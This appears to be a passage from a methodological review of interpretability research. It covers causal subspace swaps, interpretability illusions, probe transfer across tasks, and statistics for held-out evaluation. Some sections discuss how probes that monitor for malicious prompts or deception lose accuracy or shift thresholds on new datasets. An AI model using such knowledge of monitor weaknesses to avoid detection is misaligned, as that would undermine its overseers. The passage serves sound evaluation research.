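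They showed that this can happen in practice on the task of naming the indirect object. With a reversible neural network in place of the rotation, interchange accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so there was no mechanism to find. They measured accuracy on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out split did not expose the problem. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. This supports keeping the map linear, though doing so assumes that the model stores the information linearly. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control.

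Even a linear swap can mislead, because it can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies its input x through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first unit therefore has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. Suppose the network is run on an input of 1, and the component of its hidden values along the direction that combines the first two units equally is replaced with the component from an input of 5. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as expected, but only because the swap activated the second unit. The swap would succeed for any other pair of inputs too, so testing more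 examples of this kind couldn't reveal the problem.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Changing activations along a direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Changing activations along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so that the model usually preferred the wrong name, and by 127.5% after the same correction.

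Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this correction also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, it removes 80% of the effect of the third unit, which does carry the signal. They also point out that the MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of only 4.2%, which they regard as finding nothing, and that another experiment fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components can contribute to one answer. Both groups found a strong direction in the main stream, so they agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues sensibly ask for many training examples and separate test examples, but the three-unit network shows that these aren't always enough.

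A held-out task is a harder test, because the disconnected part would have to vary in the right way there too. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues had already shown why such tests matter in 2023, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified trained transformers, for example by keeping only the main dimensions of their internal representations. The simplified versions could match the originals closely on familiar data but much less well on new kinds of input. Sometimes only the original generalised, and sometimes only the simplified version did.

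### From paintings to beliefs

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested a DAS subspace across different kinds of context. Their prompts say, for example, that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. Other versions replace the painting with a belief, yesterday, or a hypothetical situation. The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type of context so that a swap makes the model give the alternative colour. They then used it unchanged on the other types, and measured transfer as

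transfer index = (flips on other types − flips from a random subspace) / (flips on own type − flips from a random subspace)

If a subspace flips 83% of answers on other types and 100% on its own type, while a random subspace flips 38%, the index is (0.83 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.73. Before the test, the team set 0.7 as the minimum index for calling the mechanism shared. In all three models, the subspaces flipped every answer on their own type.

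| Model | Transfer index | Range over three runs | Share of answers flipped on other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 | 81–85% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 | 79–84% |

All three averages pass the threshold, but Qwen and Falcon3 each had a run below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. A subspace trained on the past also worked on the future, a case the team added later. Its flip rates were 0.81 to 0.90, compared with at most 0.33 for random subspaces.

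The swap might just carry the colour green from one prompt to the other, which would work for any context. Steele and colleagues checked this for paintings on Qwen models by copying from a prompt with a different colour. The models then usually gave the alternative colour from their own prompt, and gave the copied colour at most 13% of the time. Repeating this check for every pair of contexts would make the transfer result more convincing. The concern is most serious for Qwen2.5-3B, where the swap is at layer 34 of 36, close to the output. But Pythia had the best transfer with a swap at layer 19 of 32, so colour information in late layers probably doesn't fully explain the result.

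The prompts also share a template and four colours, so the test changes the context much more than the task. A related experiment did change the task. Qwen had to apply a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour that the model reports did so every time but never changed who received the object, so its control did not carry over to the new task. A subspace trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was weaker on Falcon3, where the colour subspace changed the recipient 49% of the time.

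In larger models, a subspace that selects what Alice *used to* believe had no effect on selecting what she believes now, and a subspace for her current beliefs had no effect on selecting her past ones. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model creates a new selector for each combined context, such as past belief. They also note that training a subspace to tell two contexts apart makes it more likely to find a difference between them. The results therefore support a shared mechanism only for several simple contexts in small models, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

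### From sums to months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model could count around a circle of twelve, or add 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. They trained separate DAS subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. In all four tasks, the model combined the two inputs at layer 18.

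They then swapped activations between tasks. If the model uses ordinary sums to answer questions about months, copying activations from "6+8=" into any such question should give February. At layer 18, swaps from addition prompts gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy. Copying from a months question into an addition prompt gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Months questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers after the swap, and the model never answered with a month.

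This result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the swap copies a finished answer, because an addition prompt contains no month to copy. But the swaps used the subspaces of both tasks together, so this isn't a pure held-out test.

Another experiment came closer. The team trained linear probes on addition alone to predict

sin(2πn / T) and cos(2πn / T)

where n is the sum and T is a period. With T = 10 the pair tracks the last digit, and with T = 2 it tracks whether the sum is even. Changing these values in the other tasks should change the sum. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, for example, so setting it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The interventions did shift the outputs towards the intended targets in all the tasks.

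Two parts of the method weaken this result. The researchers had to make the values ten times their normal size, which takes the activations far outside their usual range. They also chose the periods for each task by comparing the probes with that task's own DAS subspace, so the target data influenced the intervention.

The neurons provide more independent evidence. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons at layer 18 that write strongly into each task's subspace. They found 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Apart from one neuron for hours, all the neurons for the other tasks were also among the 28 for addition. The 28 make up 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP layer, and the subspaces came from separate fits, so the overlap can't be due to chance. Disabling the 28 lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the layer lowered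 it only to 86%. The neurons also fire at regular intervals as the sum increases, which fits addition better than a general-purpose role. The study tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards.

### One judgment under different instructions

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use a subspace in the opposite way, finding what changes with the instructions and removing it from a probe in the hope that the model's judgment remains. Their main result is a probe readout rather than a causal swap.

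They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and fitted a linear probe at the final layer, just before the "Yes" or "No". The probe's AUROC was 0.815, but it fell to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" To correct this, they gave the model the same question and proposed answer under two instructions, subtracted the activations, and found the directions, typically about eight, that recurred across many such differences. If E holds these directions and w is the probe, the corrected probe is (I − EEᵀ)w, which is w without its component in the subspace they span. Finding this subspace doesn't require labels for which answers are correct.

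The table gives AUROCs for four instructions that the team left out when estimating the subspace, averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

| New instruction | Original probe | Corrected probe | Probe fitted on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect?" instead of "correct?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
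| "0" means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |

Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Erasing the information about which instruction the model had received didn't help, and removing the directions of greatest variation made performance on the negated question worse. With a new family of wordings, the correction still raised the score on the negated question from 0.652 to 0.792. It also improved scores for judging whether one statement follows from another (0.504 to 0.827 on negated questions) and whether a response is safe (0.480 to 0.891).

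However, Jang and colleagues estimated the subspace for correctness partly from pairs of ordinary and negated questions in the other two tasks, so negation was not entirely new to the method. Without these pairs, the corrected score on the negated question was 0.733 instead of 0.802. About half of the recovery therefore came from response formats alone, and the rest depended on the negated pairs.

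The choice of layer matters here too. Halfway through the models, an uncorrected probe scored 0.786 on the ordinary question and 0.783 on the negated one. Using an earlier layer would have avoided nearly all of the problem, though the probe would have scored about two points lower than the corrected probe at the end of the models.

The test also keeps the questions and proposed answers the same when the instruction changes, so a text classifier that ignored the instruction would keep its score too. A stable score therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe reads a judgment. Adding the probe direction to the model's activations gives further evidence. The researchers fitted the direction on the Yes/No format, three quarters of the way through the model, and also added it in other formats. Adding one unit raised the model's raw score for "correct" relative to "incorrect" by 2.39 in the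 Yes/No format, by 1.30 when "A" meant correct and by 0.46 when "B" meant correct. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels changed this score by at most 0.005.

The direction thus affects verdicts in formats not used to fit it, but the effect is small. Going from one unit below the normal activation to one unit above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3, 4.3 and 2.7 percentage points in the three formats. At nine tenths of the model's depth, the effect in the "B" format was slightly reversed.

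## Counting tasks, reporting the spread and wording the claim

A held-out test usually produces one score for each task. Suppose researchers fit a probe on one task and test it on six others, with 400 examples per task, half of them positive. The AUROCs are 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.85. How precise that mean is depends on what they want to claim. For new examples of the same six tasks, it is accurate to within about 0.015, because there are 2,400 examples. It is much less precise for a claim about new tasks, because the sample size is then only six.

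*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells an argument that Clark made in 1973 about psychology experiments on language. If an experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and finds that people do a task better with the nouns, another experimenter who picks different words may find no difference. Testing more people on the first list wouldn't show whether the result holds for other words, because it may depend on the ones chosen. In a test of a probe, the datasets correspond to the words and the examples to the people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population of questions, so its error bars cover new questions but not new tasks.

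### Two intervals from six scores

For k tasks with a mean score of m and a standard deviation of s, the usual 95% intervals are

mean over all such tasks: m ± t · s / √k

one new task: m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

Here s is 0.115, and t is 2.57, which accounts for s being estimated from only six scores. The interval for the mean is 0.73 to 0.97. The interval for one new task is 0.53 to 1.17, with the upper end capped at the maximum score of 1. The probe is therefore very likely to beat chance on average, but it could be almost useless on the next task.

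Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that medical researchers often report only an interval for the average effect when they need one for the effect in a new study. In their example of 14 studies on eating disorders, the first interval is 0.19 to 0.53 and the second is −0.01 to 0.74.

More examples per dataset would hardly narrow either interval, because with 400 examples each, sampling error accounts for less than 3% of the variance among the six scores. More tasks would mainly narrow the interval for the mean. If the spread stayed the same with 24 tasks, that interval would be 0.80–0.90, but the interval for a new task would still start at 0.61.

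A fixed number of examples is therefore better spread over many tasks. Using 24 tasks with 100 examples each, instead of six with 400 each, would roughly halve the standard error of the mean, from 0.047 to 0.024. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) project a similar gain for rankings of AI models that work as agents. They estimate that spreading the same number of test items over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise a ranking's reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

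### What counts as another task

If the researchers fit the probe in four models and test it on the same six datasets, they get 24 scores. Entering 24 for k would make the interval for the mean much too narrow, because a dataset that is hard in one model is probably hard in the others. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) likewise warns that testing AI agents by running four models on three tasks doesn't produce twelve independent results.

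One remedy is to average each dataset's scores over the models and calculate the intervals from the six averages. Another is to resample whole tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which has 15 tasks with five attempts at each, draws 15 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result from all five attempts at each task drawn. It repeats this 10,000 times. The resulting intervals are typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treat every attempt as independent. A claim about new models needs a separate count of the models tested, and as Trott points out, the available models aren't a representative sample of possible models either.

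The independent tests in a transfer matrix are also easy to overcount. The retest of Apollo's deception data had 30 cross-dataset tests, but they came from only three datasets and five models.

Datasets may also be closely related. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) separates independent from dependent datasets, and notes that some differ only technically and could be combined. David and colleagues list the same source repository for two of their 29 datasets, both made up of Python exercises, so those two are probably not independent.

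The right unit to count also depends on the claim. Six collections of harmful requests count as six units if the claim is about new collections of such requests, but as one if it is about new tasks.

### Why the intervals are only rough

Both intervals assume that scores on different tasks are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful here because five scores lie close together, one is far below them, and none can exceed 1. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, found in simulations that AUROCs are often skewed across studies. They recommend converting each one to log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)) before calculating, which changes the interval for a new task to about 0.46 to 0.98. Higgins and colleagues use a larger value of t, which on the original scale would lower the bottom of the interval from 0.53 to 0.50. Under all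 three versions, the score on the next task could be close to chance. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution with such intervals even when they cover about the right share of new results on average.

The other assumption is that the tasks are a random draw from all the tasks the claim covers. But researchers choose datasets that are public, familiar and easy to label. Even the questions within a benchmark are seldom a random sample. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 39% relied at least partly on whatever data was readily available, and 17% used some random sampling.

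Leaving out one low-scoring dataset can change the conclusion. Without the score of 0.62, the other five scores would give an interval of 0.81 to 0.98 for a new task, and such a low score would look almost impossible.

Higgins and colleagues offer a weaker condition than random sampling, which is that nobody could say in advance which tasks would score higher. This would let researchers use chosen benchmarks, but the interval would apply only to new tasks that also meet the condition. If the six test tasks involved short English prompts and the next task involves long transcripts in another language, there is good reason to expect a lower score, and the interval doesn't apply.

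In a leave-one-dataset-out test with six datasets, any two of the probes share four of their five training datasets, so their scores aren't fully independent. In a worked example of this kind of overlap in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), the difference between two methods has p = 0.00006 if the 50 repeated splits are treated as independent, but p = 0.09 after a standard correction. A probe fitted on one source and tested on six targets avoids the overlap, but all six results then depend on the choice of source.

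### A test on 29 datasets

The leave-one-dataset-out results of David and colleagues show how large the spread can be. The table covers all five types of probe they used for malicious prompts, on the seven datasets that contain both classes. The third column gives the ranges calculated from the published averages and standard deviations using the formula for one new task, and the upper end of the range is 1 for every probe.

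| Probe | Mean AUROC (standard deviation) | Lower end for a new dataset | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 (0.164) | 0.39 | 0.796 |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.863 (0.127) | 0.53 | 0.845 |
| Nonlinear, average over all tokens | 0.844 (0.131) | 0.50 | 0.747 |
| Nonlinear, weighted by attention | 0.918 (0.057) | 0.77 | 0.810 |
| Nonlinear, highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 (0.084) | 0.66 | 0.839 |

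The attention probe has the best mean, 0.918, compared with 0.998 for the linear probe under ordinary cross-validation. The attention probe's lead may be partly luck, because it is the best of five probes on only seven datasets. The linear probe's interval extends below 0.5, so the probe might rank the prompts in a new dataset backwards.

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the standard deviation of accuracy across all 29 held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 across ordinary folds. Elsewhere they give the 0.01 figure for AUROC, and in percentage points, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. But the ordinary folds clearly varied far less, as expected, because they are random parts of one collection. Error bars from such folds are therefore almost useless for predicting performance on a new dataset.

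### Pooled and per-dataset scores

The mean AUROC in the table compares malicious prompts only with benign prompts from the same dataset. The pooled AUROC compares every malicious prompt in the seven datasets with every benign one. One dataset supplies nearly half of the malicious prompts but only 5% of the benign ones. Going by the published sizes, only about one in eight of these pairs comes from a single dataset, so the pooled AUROC mostly measures whether malicious prompts from one source score higher than benign prompts from another.

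As in the earlier example of two probes with different score ranges, that comparison fails if scores shift between datasets. Holding out datasets can itself cause such a shift. Suppose there are ten equally large datasets, five entirely malicious and five entirely benign, and a probe has learned only the share of malicious prompts in its training data, which it gives every prompt as a score. That share is 4/9 (0.44) when a malicious dataset is held out and 5/9 (0.56) when a benign one is. Every malicious prompt therefore scores below every benign one, and the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from an uninformative probe.

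*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports a strong downward bias of this kind in synthetic and real data. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, classifiers trained on shuffled labels had a mean pooled AUROC of 0.41 when the folds had unequal class shares and 0.48 to 0.49 when the folds were balanced. David and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in training, which should remove most of this bias, so the gaps in their table more likely come from shifting scores.

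The mean per-dataset AUROC should usually be the main result for a claim about new datasets. The pooled AUROC is useful for judging whether one scale works across sources, as long as the report labels both figures.

### When a fixed threshold fails

A fixed threshold can also become unreliable when scores shift, as happened with some truth and deception probes. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) found the same problem in software that recognises facial movements. For one movement, the AUROC stayed above 0.92 on several held-out datasets, while a performance measure based on a fixed threshold of 0.5 varied more.

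A probe's best threshold can vary widely with the style of the text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that tell correct from incorrect medical answers. On Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was 0.64 for textbook language, 0.97 for a patient's wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial language. These are the best values on the test data, and they're probably noisy because the probes were only moderately accurate, but no single threshold would be close to all four.

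David and colleagues found that the linear probe correctly passed only 7.3% of the prompts in a dataset of benign tool-use requests, while the attention probe passed 99.5%. They attribute the worst failures to shifting scores, but this is hard to check on datasets with a single class because AUROC can't be computed for them.

The mixed datasets show that shifting scores aren't the only problem. Even with the threshold reset on each dataset to give 1% false alarms, the linear probe caught 93.5% of malicious prompts in one dataset and 2.4% in another. It caught 0.5% in a third, but that dataset has only about 50 benign prompts, too few to set a meaningful 1% threshold.

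Reading the activation after a fixed passage may help. David and colleagues added about 30 neutral tokens after each prompt and retrained the linear probe on the activation at the end of those tokens. Accuracy on left-out datasets at the 0.5 threshold rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, and the mean detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 38.9% to 47.2%.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

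Baygin and colleagues give a 14-item checklist for machine-learning studies in general. The shorter checklist below adapts it to claims about internal structures and adds a request from *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) that authors justify how they chose their test material.

| What authors should report | What should worry a reviewer |
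|---|---|
| What the claim treats as new: examples, wordings, datasets, tasks or models | The title covers more than the tests varied |
| How they chose the test tasks, and how many are independent | The sample size counts examples, models or cells of a matrix |
| Which data determined the layer, sign, threshold and other settings | Held-out labels influenced a choice |
| The model's own accuracy on each held-out task | The structure fails where the model can't do the task |
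| Text-only floors for probes, and random and unrelated-task controls for circuits | Chance is the only baseline |
| Every task's score, the spread and the interval for a new task | Only an average appears |
| Per-dataset AUROC, and results at a threshold fixed in advance | A claim about monitoring depends on AUROC alone |
| The data splits and held-out predictions | Nobody else could recalculate the scores |

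### Matching the sentence to the evidence

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) is a good example of careful wording. A probe's AUROC fell in all six transfer tests, by 0.040 to 0.270, and every confidence interval excluded zero. But all six tests transferred the probe between the same two sets of maths problems, and the model's numerical precision and reply limit changed along with the dataset. The study therefore concludes only that the probe fails under the combined change, and says it can't isolate the cause.

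The following three sentences apply the same care to invented results. The first two use the six scores above.

1. *"A linear probe fitted on one task separated the classes well on five of six other tasks (AUROC 0.86 to 0.93) and weakly on the sixth (0.62)."* This describes what the probe can read on the tested tasks. It doesn't say that the model uses the information or that the direction is the only one.
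2. *"If new tasks resemble these six, the AUROC on the next one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1."* This makes a claim about new tasks and states the condition it depends on. Someone who wants to use the probe on a new task can see that they need labelled examples from it first.
3. *"Adding the direction raised the refusal rate by 12 to 20 percentage points on three held-out tasks, compared with at most 2 points for random directions of the same length."* This supports a causal effect on those three tasks and, by the standard that Joshi and colleagues set for refusal, nothing broader.
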